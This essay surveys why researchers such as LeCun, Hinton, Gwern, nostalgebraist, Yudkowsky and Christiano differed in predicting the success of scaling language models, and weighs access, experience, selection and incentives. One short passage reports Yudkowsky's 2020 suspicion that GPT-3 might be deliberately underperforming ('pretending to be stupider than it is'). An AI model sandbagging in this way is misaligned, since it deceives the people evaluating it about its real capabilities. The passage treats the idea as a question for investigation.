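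Some of DeepMind's staff were much keener on scale. In May 2022 the lab published Gato, a single network that could play games, describe images and control a robot arm. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reports that Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher at DeepMind, responded on Twitter with "It's all about scale now!" He had no patience with philosophical arguments about symbols, and thought that solving the remaining problems of scale would produce general AI. Those problems included better memory, more kinds of data and more efficient computation, as well as size.

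DeepMind as a whole changed course later, in response to the success of ChatGPT, a competitor's product that anybody could use. According to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai then demanded that DeepMind turn to building a large language model of its own. DeepMind had already had Gopher for about two years, but its leaders seem to have treated it as one project among many.

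### Yann LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun has had as much machine learning experience and lab access as almost anyone. He built networks that read handwriting in the late 1980s, ran Facebook's AI research lab from 2013, and shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. His lab trained the first Llama language models, which Facebook, by then renamed Meta, released in 2023. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy.

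LeCun accepts neural networks and pretraining, but he objects to training them to predict text. He used to compare intelligence to a cake, in which learning to predict raw data is the bulk of the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. In 2020 Gwern took GPT-3 as a sign that the predictive part was finally starting to work, and OpenAI later built InstructGPT with roughly the same proportions of the three kinds of learning.

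One of his arguments compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, which gives

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

This is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. From what they see, the child has learned how objects move, fall and respond to being pushed, which writers rarely explain. One objection is that most of what a child sees is repetitive, so the number of bytes overstates how much there is to learn. LeCun answers that a network needs repetition to learn by prediction.

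He also argues that mistakes build up as a model writes. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of sending the answer off course, and the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is then

$$(1 - e)^n$$

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. The argument's weak point is that it assumes the model can't recover from an error. A model that writes nearly all of a research team's code, as Leike says Claude does, must be correcting many of its own mistakes.

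LeCun would rather train systems on video, but that requires a different kind of prediction. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only tens of thousands of them, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. In 2022 he proposed that a network should instead predict an abstract description of what happens next and ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. It could use these predictions to compare the results of several actions and choose an action. He has since left Meta and started a company to work on this.

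In January 2022 LeCun told Fridman that no language model, whatever its size, would ever learn that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, because he believed no text explained this. Later language models answered such questions correctly, so he was wrong about this example. His broader point about the limits of text is still defensible, because describing what will happen to an object is easier than handling it, and AI systems passed law exams long before any robot could clear a dinner table as well as a ten-year-old.

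Hassabis and LeCun started with almost the same objection, that text contains little information about the physical world. After seeing similar models, Hassabis decided that it contains much more than he had thought, but LeCun did not. Both had run large labs and worked on neural networks for many years, so access and experience can't explain the difference.

### What changed Geoffrey Hinton's mind in 2023

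Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for about half a century by 2023, including ten years at Google, and Sutskever had been his student. He was not late to believe in scale. De Freitas says he learned that lesson from Hinton about a decade before Gato. After GPT-3 came out, Hinton joked that the answer to life, the universe and everything was "just 4.398 trillion parameters". (That number is 2<sup>42</sup>, and 42 is the answer in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.)

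His view of the danger changed in 2023. He had already worried about misuse. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes an earlier exchange in which he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. He carried on with his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". But he had thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought so.

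He gave some of his reasons to *MIT Technology Review* that month. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he put the largest language models at a trillion at most, yet he said GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. Taken literally, those figures mean that GPT-4 stored at least ten thousand times as much general knowledge per connection. Hinton had long assumed that the brain must learn better than the algorithm that trains neural networks, but he now suspected that the algorithm was better.

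Hinton's attempt to design low-power analogue hardware also made him appreciate how easily digital models share knowledge. A thousand copies of a digital network can each train on different data and then combine their parameter changes, so that every copy gains what the others learned. People have to explain things slowly, in words. On the analogue hardware, no two networks would be exactly alike, so they could not share knowledge this way.

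None of this depended on secret results. Anyone could try GPT-4 from March 2023, and researchers had been copying parameters between networks for decades. Hinton's experience helped him see why these facts mattered, but his long-standing confidence in the brain may have made him slower to see it.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

A few famous people could all be exceptions, but *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers across natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper and about six months after OpenAI dropped its waiting list. The results cover 327 researchers who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and 86% of them had published five or more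 peer-reviewed papers.

Michael and colleagues asked researchers whether, with the compute and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% agreed. Respondents also guessed how many of their peers would agree, choosing from five ranges, and the average guess was 47%. The gap between the guess and the actual result was larger than for any other question in the survey.

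| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring fields | 82% | 53% |

The statement about scaling is extreme, since it covers every important problem and rules out new techniques. Someone could expect a great deal from larger models and still disagree with it. In the same survey, 57% said recent large-scale models were significant steps towards general AI, so at least roughly 40% must have held this view while rejecting the idea that scale would be enough. Half of respondents also thought explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar or word senses,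 would be necessary for some important problems.

Michael and colleagues' results also allow a rough test of access, because 22% of the researchers worked in industry. Two of the ten strongest correlations between people's backgrounds and their opinions involve working in industry, but neither concerns the statement about scaling. The correlation between working in industry and agreeing with that statement can therefore be no more than about 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If all answers were a simple yes or no, that would mean about 30% of industry researchers agreed, compared with 13% of the others. Industry researchers could therefore have been more than twice as likely to believe in scaling, but most of them still would not have believed in it.

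Working in industry is only a rough proxy for access, since most companies weren't training anything like GPT-3. The sample also isn't random. It covers about 5% of the researchers who qualified, with too many from the United States and too few from Asia, and over a third heard about the survey on Twitter. But the sample would have to be very biased to show 17% if the true share were a majority.

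### How language researchers reacted to GPT-3

Many of the 19 current and former language researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's oral history were unimpressed by the transformer in 2017. Ellie Pavlick remembers one of its inventors cheerfully telling a workshop how little it owed to any insight about language, and the audience concluding that it was "all just hacks". Ray Mooney, who has run an AI laboratory at the University of Texas, discussed the transformer paper in his reading group and found it mildly interesting, while his student Nazneen Rajani thought it was a turning point. Mooney still considers the transformer conceptually wrong as a model of how to process language, but says he hadn't realised what such a model could do with enough data.

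Sam Bowman, then a professor at New York University, helped run a public ranking of language systems and often had to check submissions, so he saw everyone's results as they arrived. More and more of the best ones came from old or simple ideas at a larger scale. Most of his colleagues assumed that transformers would need new breakthroughs to get much better than BERT, Google's 2018 model, but Bowman concluded that scale would largely determine how much they improved. Seeing many groups' results may have been more useful to him than close knowledge of one lab's models would have been. He later joined Anthropic.

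Julian Michael, first author on the 2022 survey, could see that larger models would do better on any test researchers gave them, but he didn't find this inherently interesting. He may have disagreed with the enthusiasts mainly about what makes good research, although someone like him looks slow to be persuaded.

Trying GPT-3 firsthand had a much stronger effect than reading about transformers. Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show his group that it was a party trick that would fail at logic questions, but after several attempts he had to admit to them that it was much more than that. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tested it on his recent students' dissertation topics. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he describes the experience as a career-existential crisis.

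Both men had been experts in language processing for years, but their expertise didn't lead them to predict what GPT-3 could do. Once they could use it, their experience made the evidence count for more, because they knew exactly which questions to ask and how hard the tasks had been.

Many of their colleagues avoided that kind of experience. OpenAI charged for GPT-3 and kept its parameters private, and for a while, Bowman says, researchers in the field frowned on papers mainly about it. Critics called such work "API science", after the interface through which people used the model. Anna Rogers considered building another benchmark but decided it would amount to free product testing. These were reasonable objections to studying GPT-3 scientifically, but they also discouraged people who had spent their careers on language from working much with the strongest model of the day.

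Bowman adds that the people who worked on scaling in industry had never been close to academic NLP and that the two groups hardly talked. Liam Dugan, then a new doctoral student, read the survey's statements at a conference in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and thought they sounded like the work of "nutcases".

Like Hassabis, these researchers described their earlier views in hindsight. But some of them are still not persuaded at all. Bender calls the field's turn to chatbots a dead end, and Rogers doesn't think anyone has solved language.

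### When experience gets in the way

In his 2023 conversation with Midha, Amodei contrasts fields such as biology, where a newcomer needs years to learn what others know, with fields that are young or moving quickly. He says that talented generalists in a fast-moving field can often outperform people who have worked in it much longer, and that a lot of prior knowledge can be a disadvantage.

Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and had trained neural networks for years, including small language models. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he says that around 2011 progress depended on better algorithms, and that he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times as big. He realised that this had changed only when the GPT-3 paper came out. By then he was working at Tesla, so he learned about it when everybody else did. His 2011 view was a sensible conclusion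 from the networks of that time, but it had gone out of date.

Knowing how a system works can also make it less impressive. Gwern quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on the chess matches between Garry Kasparov and IBM's computer Deep Blue. Kasparov saw signs of a mind in the machine's play. Its engineers knew it as a very fast calculator and didn't understand chess well enough to see what he saw. Moravec expected the engineers who knew advanced robots best to be the last to credit them with minds. Potts and Callison-Burch judged GPT-3 as experts in the task, which put them in something like Kasparov's position.

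Midha mentions that four of Anthropic's first seven founders had backgrounds in physics rather than traditional AI. Amodei replies that physicists were a good source of talented people without experience in the field. He says that Anthropic has kept hiring them and has statistics showing that this works, though he doesn't give any.

But these physicists didn't stay inexperienced for long. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, two of Anthropic's founders, were theoretical physicists before they worked on the experiments behind OpenAI's scaling laws. By January 2020 they probably knew more about how size affects a language model than most people who had spent twenty years in NLP. So the physicists are evidence against the value of long experience with older methods, but not against the value of training large language models. Also, a company that seeks out physicists will employ many of them whether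 or not physics helped anyone foresee the progress of these models.

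## People outside the labs who judged from published results

People outside the labs learned about GPT-2 and GPT-3 from the same announcements and papers, so early access can't explain why they drew different conclusions. They differed in practical experience. If that explains early belief, people who had trained models at home should have taken language models seriously before people who had only read about them. But the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, one of the earliest enthusiasts, seems only to have read about GPT-2.

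### Scott Alexander and the predictive brain

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, and within a week Alexander argued that it was a significant step towards general AI. A blog post by Interweave Consulting (2019) traces his excitement to the thesis that all intelligence is predictive modelling.

In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that the brain takes in sense data, predicts what will come next, and builds a model of the world along the way. Someone trying to predict a chirping noise might arrive at the concept of a bird, which also helps them predict whether there is a winged animal nearby and whether shooting an arrow at it will stop the noise. He admitted that it would be an exaggeration to say the brain does nothing else, but he called prediction a pretty general algorithm. GPT-2's samples reminded him of dreams,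 and he thought the dreaming brain worked the same way.

A machine learning researcher wrote to Alexander to object that GPT-2 only blended up the internet and served it back. In *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, which the SSC Podcast (2019) released on 21 February, Alexander replied that this was probably true of people as well. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, and a more careful one changes a few words. If the difference between copying and understanding is one of degree, as the example suggests, calling GPT-2 a copier does little to settle whether it understands anything.

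The researcher presumably knew far more about neural networks than Alexander did and was less impressed. Alexander had been writing about predictive theories of the brain since at least 2017, so he already thought it more likely that a text predictor could become intelligent. But he couldn't infer from his theory how large the predictor would have to be. OpenAI itself described GPT-2's scores on tasks such as translation as far from the best available. Alexander was right about the direction of progress, but he could hardly have judged its speed from the evidence he had.

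### Forecasts from public trends

On 21 March 2019, five weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, a member of an online forum guessed that GPT-3 would come in 2020, with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters and about 400 gigabytes of training text. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI had filtered its main source of web text down to 570 gigabytes. The guess about size is impressive because repeating the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 would have given only about 20 billion parameters. The forecaster wrongly expected that GPT-3 would handle pictures and that the public would not hear of it until 2021.

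After GPT-3 came out, outsiders had much more to work with. The forum post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used a scaling law to predict the loss of future models from their size and data, and fitted S-shaped curves to carry most of the benchmark scores forward. It estimated the training compute of very large models as

$$C = 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, each used once. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's own figure was 3,640. Nobody needed a laboratory to do this, although the result depended on whether the benchmark curves kept their shape.

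Daniel Kokotajlo, who had trained as a philosopher and then worked on AI forecasting, was among those who expected the fastest progress. In November 2020 he asked publicly how he could bet on short timelines, meaning the early arrival of very powerful AI. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario in which people were talking to entertaining but unreliable chatbots by 2022. He published these views before he joined OpenAI in 2022, so access there can't have caused them. He also had no record of building language models.

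### Gwern's poems and the scaling hypothesis

Gwern had hands-on machine learning experience but no lab access, and had also been a sceptic. Between about 2004 and 2010, Gwern thought advocates of the scaling hypothesis were doing numerology, because nobody then had a general algorithm that could use more computing power. In 2020 Gwern conceded, "I was wrong and they were right."

By then Gwern had trained small networks to predict text one character at a time, and in 2019 had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write poetry. This gave Gwern an informal measure of progress, the number of samples it took to find one worth sharing.

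| Model | Samples read for each good one |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | A few hundred |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 50 to 100 |
| GPT-3, with a well-chosen prompt | About 5, perhaps 3 |

The measure is subjective, but GPT-3's result is more impressive because, unlike the GPT-2 models, it had not been fine-tuned on poetry. Someone who had read hundreds of bad poems to find a good one was well placed to notice the difference, which most readers would not have seen from a small fall in the loss.

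But Gwern's experience had not produced a confident forecast. In early 2020 Gwern still thought the scaling curves were probably starting to bend. Gwern had also found the theoretical argument for language models unconvincing. According to that argument, a model that predicted the next character of English text as well as a person does, at roughly 0.7 bits per character, would have to know most of what people know. Gwern accepted the logic but said it felt "too much like a magic trick", because there might not be enough text in the world to train such a model, or the model might have to be impossibly large. GPT-3 mattered because it suggested that large gains were affordable. Gwern thought models with trillions of parameters might cost between $10 million and $100 million to train.

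In a later forum discussion, Gwern gave two reasons for having been right about deep learning when Yudkowsky was wrong: paying closer attention to the research literature and keeping a catalogue of cases where larger networks worked better. An outsider could do both without training a model. The poems may have made GPT-3 more striking, but by Gwern's own account, much of the judgment came from reading.

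Gwern was less successful at predicting what companies would do. In 2020 Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, Gwern predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its competitors rushed to follow. Gwern has since called that prediction the most important one the essay got wrong.

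### The volunteers at EleutherAI

A group of volunteers began organising online in July 2020 to build open versions of GPT-3, and named themselves EleutherAI. One founder, Connor Leahy, had tried to reproduce GPT-2 as a student in Munich the year before. The group released a model with 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021 and one with about 6 billion that June, both trained on chips that Google lent to researchers.

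EleutherAI's members learned a lot about language models by building them, but they started because they already thought GPT-3 was important, so their practical experience was partly a result of their belief. Counting everyone who had trained a large language model by 2021 would therefore exaggerate how often the training had persuaded people.

### Nostalgebraist's doubts about larger models

The most detailed sceptical case came from nostalgebraist (2021), who used EleutherAI's models almost as soon as they came out. *larger language models may disappoint you* argued that much of the progress people saw in GPT-3 was already present in far smaller models. He ran a chatbot on Tumblr, first with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and later with the full version and two EleutherAI models. He drafted the essay in July and published it unfinished in November, with notes on claims he no longer fully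 endorsed.

In 2020 he had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing because of its tests, and he distinguished this from calling the model disappointing. He compared OpenAI to people who find a superintelligent alien and report only the IQ score it gets while drunk and playing eight games of chess at once.

He agreed with the enthusiasts that more compute and data would keep lowering the loss, that the loss might fall until only the true randomness of text was left, and that a model which got that far would have a large share of human abilities. But none of this shows how quickly a model gets smarter as its loss falls. Somebody will probably pay for the next useful gain if it takes ten times more compute, but nobody ever will if it takes 10<sup>100</sup> times more. The main evidence for rapid gains was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and he doubted that anyone had measured this properly.

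His reason was that training rewards a language model for continuing text plausibly, including text by people who make mistakes. A wrong answer may mean that the model can't do the task, or that it is imitating somebody who can't. Larger models get better both at inferring the task from the prompt and at doing it, so a rising few-shot score combines the two improvements.

BERT-Large is about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, but after fine-tuning it did about as well on most of the benchmarks he looked at. Some of these benchmarks had only a few hundred training examples. He argued that either GPT-3 could do much more than few-shot tests showed, or 500 times as many parameters had added hardly any intelligence.

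He found support in experiments by janus, a pseudonymous GPT-3 user, who had tried to reproduce OpenAI's French translation results. When janus gave GPT-3 no examples, it often didn't attempt a translation and might output a blank line or more French. Examples helped mainly by making clear that the user wanted a translation. The model had learned French in pretraining, though OpenAI's phrase "few-shot learners" could suggest that it was learning French from the prompt.

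Nostalgebraist also argued that the shape of the loss function rewards a model more for fixing its worst predictions than for perfecting good ones, so a growing model should become passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything. The smallest GPT-2 had amazed him more than any larger model did, and he thought scaling mostly removed errors from abilities that were already there. In one sample, GPT-3 summarised a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing, then abruptly switched to a cheerful review. He thought larger models would go longer between failures of this kind, but that the failures would be just as bad.

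Nostalgebraist had read samples from many sizes of model, much as Gwern had, and knew that Gwern judged models by counting good samples. He objected that two students can both get half the answers right on a maths exam when one knows half the material and the other knows all of it but fails at random. Counting good samples can't distinguish these cases. The two writers had experience with much the same models, but Gwern paid more attention to how often the models succeeded, and nostalgebraist to how strange their failures were.

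### How his argument held up

Janus replied that small improvements can produce sudden new abilities when a task has many steps, such as one that takes 100 tokens and fails if a single token is bad.

| Chance that each token is acceptable | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

LeCun uses this formula to argue that language models can't work, but janus used it to explain why they might suddenly start working. Nostalgebraist said he hadn't thought of the argument. He pointed out that writing ordinary prose also takes many steps and yet improves smoothly, so a jump should appear only where a model's accuracy is passing through the critical range.

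There was already some evidence of jumps. In OpenAI's tests, models with up to 6.7 billion parameters got fewer than 20% of two-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got more than half, and the full GPT-3 got essentially all. Nostalgebraist had treated arithmetic as the only exception he knew. Before publishing, he added a note that performance on some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark, also improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. He also withdrew his claim that nobody knew how to test these models fairly, because researchers had found a way to train a small part of the input while leaving the model unchanged.

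His warning about prompts proved right, although it counted against his conclusion. Janus had found that GPT-3 sorted a list of five numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in words, and 76% when the prompt looked like Python documentation. In 2022, PaLM solved 57% of a set of school maths problems when Google researchers gave it examples with the reasoning written out, and 18% when the examples gave only the answers. Standard few-shot tests had missed an ability to reason that smaller models mostly lacked.

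Nostalgebraist correctly expected larger models to automate routine language work. But he also wrote that they wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 or even GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That view is very hard to defend now that, as Leike reports, Claude writes almost all of his team's research code.

The best defence is that he was writing about scaling up pretraining, and laboratories later added much reinforcement learning. He had also described something like what pretraining lacked. He told janus that his own thinking involved a "babbler" that proposes ideas and a "critic" that rejects most of them, and he expected a language model to need a larger system around it to act as the critic. Laboratories did later train models to check and revise their reasoning at length, but the language model itself does much of this checking, and he had doubted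 that such a network would develop that ability soon.

### What Eliezer Yudkowsky expected

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had been warning about advanced AI since long before GPT-3, but he had not predicted the success of making networks larger, which Scott Aaronson calls "the pure scaling of ML". Aaronson wrote in a 2022 comment on his own blog that Yudkowsky had told him this over dinner a couple of weeks earlier. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reproduces the comment.

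Yudkowsky took GPT-3 seriously from the start. In the summer of 2020, after seeing it apparently fail to learn a simple task, he wondered on Twitter whether this might be "the first case of an AI pretending to be stupider than it is". He said he did not want to raise the alarm prematurely and offered a bounty for an investigation. Nostalgebraist's account suggests instead that GPT-3 was continuing the text as a confused person might.

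In March 2023, Yudkowsky told Fridman that he used to say stacking more transformer layers would not lead all the way to general AI, and that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought this approach would. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes. In another discussion that year he was a little more guarded, saying GPT-4 was "a bit beyond in some ways" what he had expected. He didn't claim to know what GPT-5 would be able to do.

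Yudkowsky's defenders say this mistake was different from claiming that neural networks could never work. The brain is a large neural network, so he could hardly deny that some network can be intelligent. Gwern had always understood him to think that neural networks might work one day but would be unsafe, and to doubt that the deep learning of the 2010s would get from AlphaGo to general AI. Yudkowsky expected AI much smarter than people to be dangerous however anyone built it, so he mainly took the success of scaling to mean that there was less time left. Aaronson says it moved Yudkowsky from thinking that everyone should worry to thinking that humanity was doomed, while he himself went from thinking that not everyone needed to worry to thinking that they did.

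One critic on the forum replied that if no other approach ever had a chance, it doesn't help much to say Yudkowsky merely thought other approaches were safer. The critic also argued that many of the standard conclusions about AI risk rested on mistaken beliefs about neural networks. This seems partly right. The general case for danger can hold even if the forecast about which kind of AI comes first was wrong, but expectations about what that AI will be like have to change. Leike observed that language models learn about human values from text before anyone gives them a goal, which is one reason to revisit those expectations.

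MIRI had begun by studying idealised agents, but its own work changed a little. In November 2021, a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper and well before GPT-4, it offered $200,000 for a collection of interactive stories annotated with the narrator's thoughts, and another $1 million for a collection ten times larger. It wanted the data to train a language model that would write out its thinking so that people could inspect it.

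### The 2021 argument with Christiano

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether AI would keep improving smoothly. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until early that year, but the results they argued about were public. In one conversation, which they published with comments by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. He asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of chess programs' strength over time and say whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump.

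In a related forum discussion, someone who shared Christiano's view posted a similar graph for language, based on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that researchers had used for decades to test language models. GPT-3 produced a visible drop in prediction error at the end of the graph, but the commenter estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same level a year or two later. If so, an outsider following the trend would have predicted the direction of progress correctly but missed the date by roughly as much as the longest publication lag.

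Gwern thought the graph was precise about the wrong thing, because nobody could have used it to predict, for example, when a model would be able to hack computers. The commenter conceded that nobody had made such specific predictions, but denied that this made overall performance unpredictable. Meena's conversation ratings had risen steadily as its predictions got better, so not every useful quality improved suddenly.

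Christiano accepted that people were legitimately surprised by how smart large models seemed. He thought the interesting result was that trends had continued when pessimists had weak reasons for expecting them to break. He also expected this trend to slow eventually, because text contains some randomness that no model can predict.

Yudkowsky agreed that the loss had fallen smoothly but thought this was largely irrelevant. He wrote that GPT-2 had been shocking and that GPT-3 had added to the shock. He cared about milestones like the ability to follow a task from a prompt, and he thought no one knew how to tell in advance where on the loss curve they would appear. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict benchmarks or revenue, and that if those were the wrong measures, Yudkowsky should propose others.

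They struggled to agree on a test. Christiano suggested finding events to which Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance and he gave 5%, and seeing what happened to a batch of five. If none of them occurred, the evidence would favour Christiano by

$$\frac{0.95^5}{0.80^5} \approx 2.4$$

assuming the events were independent. That would have been a modest update after a lot of work.

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually recorded one useful disagreement, about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano less than 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores, a result Yudkowsky had considered at least twice as likely as Christiano had. Christiano had far more practical experience and had worked at the lab that built GPT-3, but his forecast was less accurate. Both men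 had thought a gold medal unlikely, however, and a single event is weak evidence about either man's general judgement.

### How much disagreement remained after publication

The GPT-3 paper showed that the loss curve continued to 175 billion parameters. Nostalgebraist, Gwern, Christiano and Yudkowsky all accepted this but still disagreed about what the lower loss meant. The public could argue about that for years, even with the same model to examine.

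In June 2022, Aaronson and Alexander debated GPT-3's significance by email with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientists Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter. Aaronson recounts in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that he and Alexander were more impressed by what GPT-3 could do, while the others were on the whole more impressed by its blunders. The GPT-3 paper had been out for two years, so a publication lag can't explain the disagreement. Experience of training large models also seems an unlikely explanation, since none of the six was known for it.

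Aaronson used to think that waiting for faster computers to produce human-level AI was one of the stupidest ideas he had ever heard, because somebody would still have to work out what to do with the computing power, and that might take centuries. By 2022 he thought the idea contained more truth than almost anyone had imagined in 2000, though he also credited inventions such as the transformer.

The writer of New Savanna saw the same results and became less certain that general AI was close. In the days of symbolic AI, when researchers wrote rules by hand, he had believed that a computer would be able to read Shakespeare in an interesting way within 20 years. He lost that hope when funding and confidence collapsed in the 1980s. He now compares general AI to a string of 10,000 Christmas lights wired so that none will light until every bulb works. GPT-3 may have replaced a hundred bad bulbs,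 but nobody knows how many are left. The comparison probably understates the value of partial success, since GPT-3 was useful without being general AI. He thinks that living through a failure like the one in the 1980s affects a person's expectations more deeply than reading about it, and his own experience had taught him to distrust the kind of progress that persuaded Aaronson.

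## Selection, incentives and hindsight as other explanations

Many of the people best known for believing early in language models worked at OpenAI or moved there, though Scott Alexander and Gwern took the models seriously without working at a lab. Those at OpenAI may have come to believe by working there, but they may instead have joined because they already believed, adopted the belief because it suited their careers, picked it up from friends, or remembered it as earlier and firmer than it was.

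### Who chose to join

Hiring alone can give a lab a high share of believers, even if working there changes nobody's mind. As an invented example, suppose 500 of 10,000 machine learning researchers believe in scaling, and a lab hires 10% of the believers but only 1% of everyone else. The lab then has 50 believers among 145 staff, or 34%, compared with under 5% of the researchers outside. A visitor could easily conclude that working at the lab had persuaded the believers.

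If selection explains the pattern, people should have stated their belief before they joined labs. Several did, but most of these earlier beliefs were weaker than the ones that now make them look prescient. Christiano and Leike took deep learning seriously before they joined labs, but they had reinforcement learning in mind, not text. Kokotajlo is a clearer case of selection, because he published his chatbot scenario before he joined OpenAI.

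The founding of Anthropic fits selection better. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without end. The group also thought that scaling alone wouldn't be enough. Members of the group left and founded Anthropic, so the company began with a concentration of believers. Their stronger belief is hard to explain by access, since by Amodei's account most of their colleagues believed less despite working at the same lab when it produced the same results.

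OpenAI's own founding fits less well. Elon Musk, a co-founder and the largest early donor, later sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these and others that OpenAI released. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build general AI yet because "we lack key ideas". He thought large clusters of computers were worth getting but less important than ideas. By June 2017, he wrote that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly.

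The change had a technical reason. In *AI and Compute*, OpenAI explained that between 2014 and 2016, splitting a training run across more processors brought diminishing returns, which limited the value of larger runs. In 2017 Sutskever wrote that researchers had recently found ways to combine hundreds of processors in one run, citing a Facebook paper that reported doing so with 256 GPUs.

OpenAI says it also learned from its Dota project that it would need far more compute than it had imagined. Each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even for a one-against-one version of the game with very small networks. So Sutskever became convinced of the importance of compute after he joined, through both public results and practical experience. Selection doesn't explain this later change in his view, though it may have brought together people who already believed in neural networks.

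### Pay, equity and status

If people come to believe whatever pays, their belief should strengthen once they have money riding on it. OpenAI did not create a company in which employees could hold equity until March 2019, a month after it announced GPT-2. In June 2015 Altman had proposed that the researchers' financial upside should be "uncorrelated to what they build", and the first staff got salaries and a small interest in start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm he ran. According to *OpenAI Email Archives*, OpenAI initially offered founding staff $175,000 each and added $100,000 the day after the launch to help fend off counter-offers. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

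The founders had been thinking about equity for longer than that. In September 2017 Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, proposed a for-profit company in which Musk would own 51.2% and the two of them and Altman would each own about 11%, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Later that month Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions. Sutskever made his strongest statements about compute that summer, while asking to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He had good reason to make compute sound decisive to a donor, although the Dota experiments did need more of it.

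Altman wrote in August 2018 that he expected to take no equity, because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted". But status and control can motivate people as much as equity. A year earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had told him they didn't understand why being chief executive was so important to him.

The best evidence against incentives as an explanation comes from people who kept their views after changing employers, as Irving and Christiano did when they left OpenAI. Amodei's departure is weaker evidence, since he founded a company with an even larger stake in scaling.

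Some early believers also warned about their own products, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Such warnings are weak evidence that a company's staff have no incentive to believe in scale. They may reduce sales, but calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors.

Sceptics have incentives too. A researcher who has spent twenty years designing ways to represent grammar has a lot to lose if a larger network makes that work unnecessary. LeCun's scepticism is harder to explain this way, because he kept criticising language models while his employer was spending heavily on them.

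### What friends and funders heard

Belief can also spread through conversation. If that happened here, outsiders with friends at a lab should have changed their minds before equally expert outsiders without such friends.

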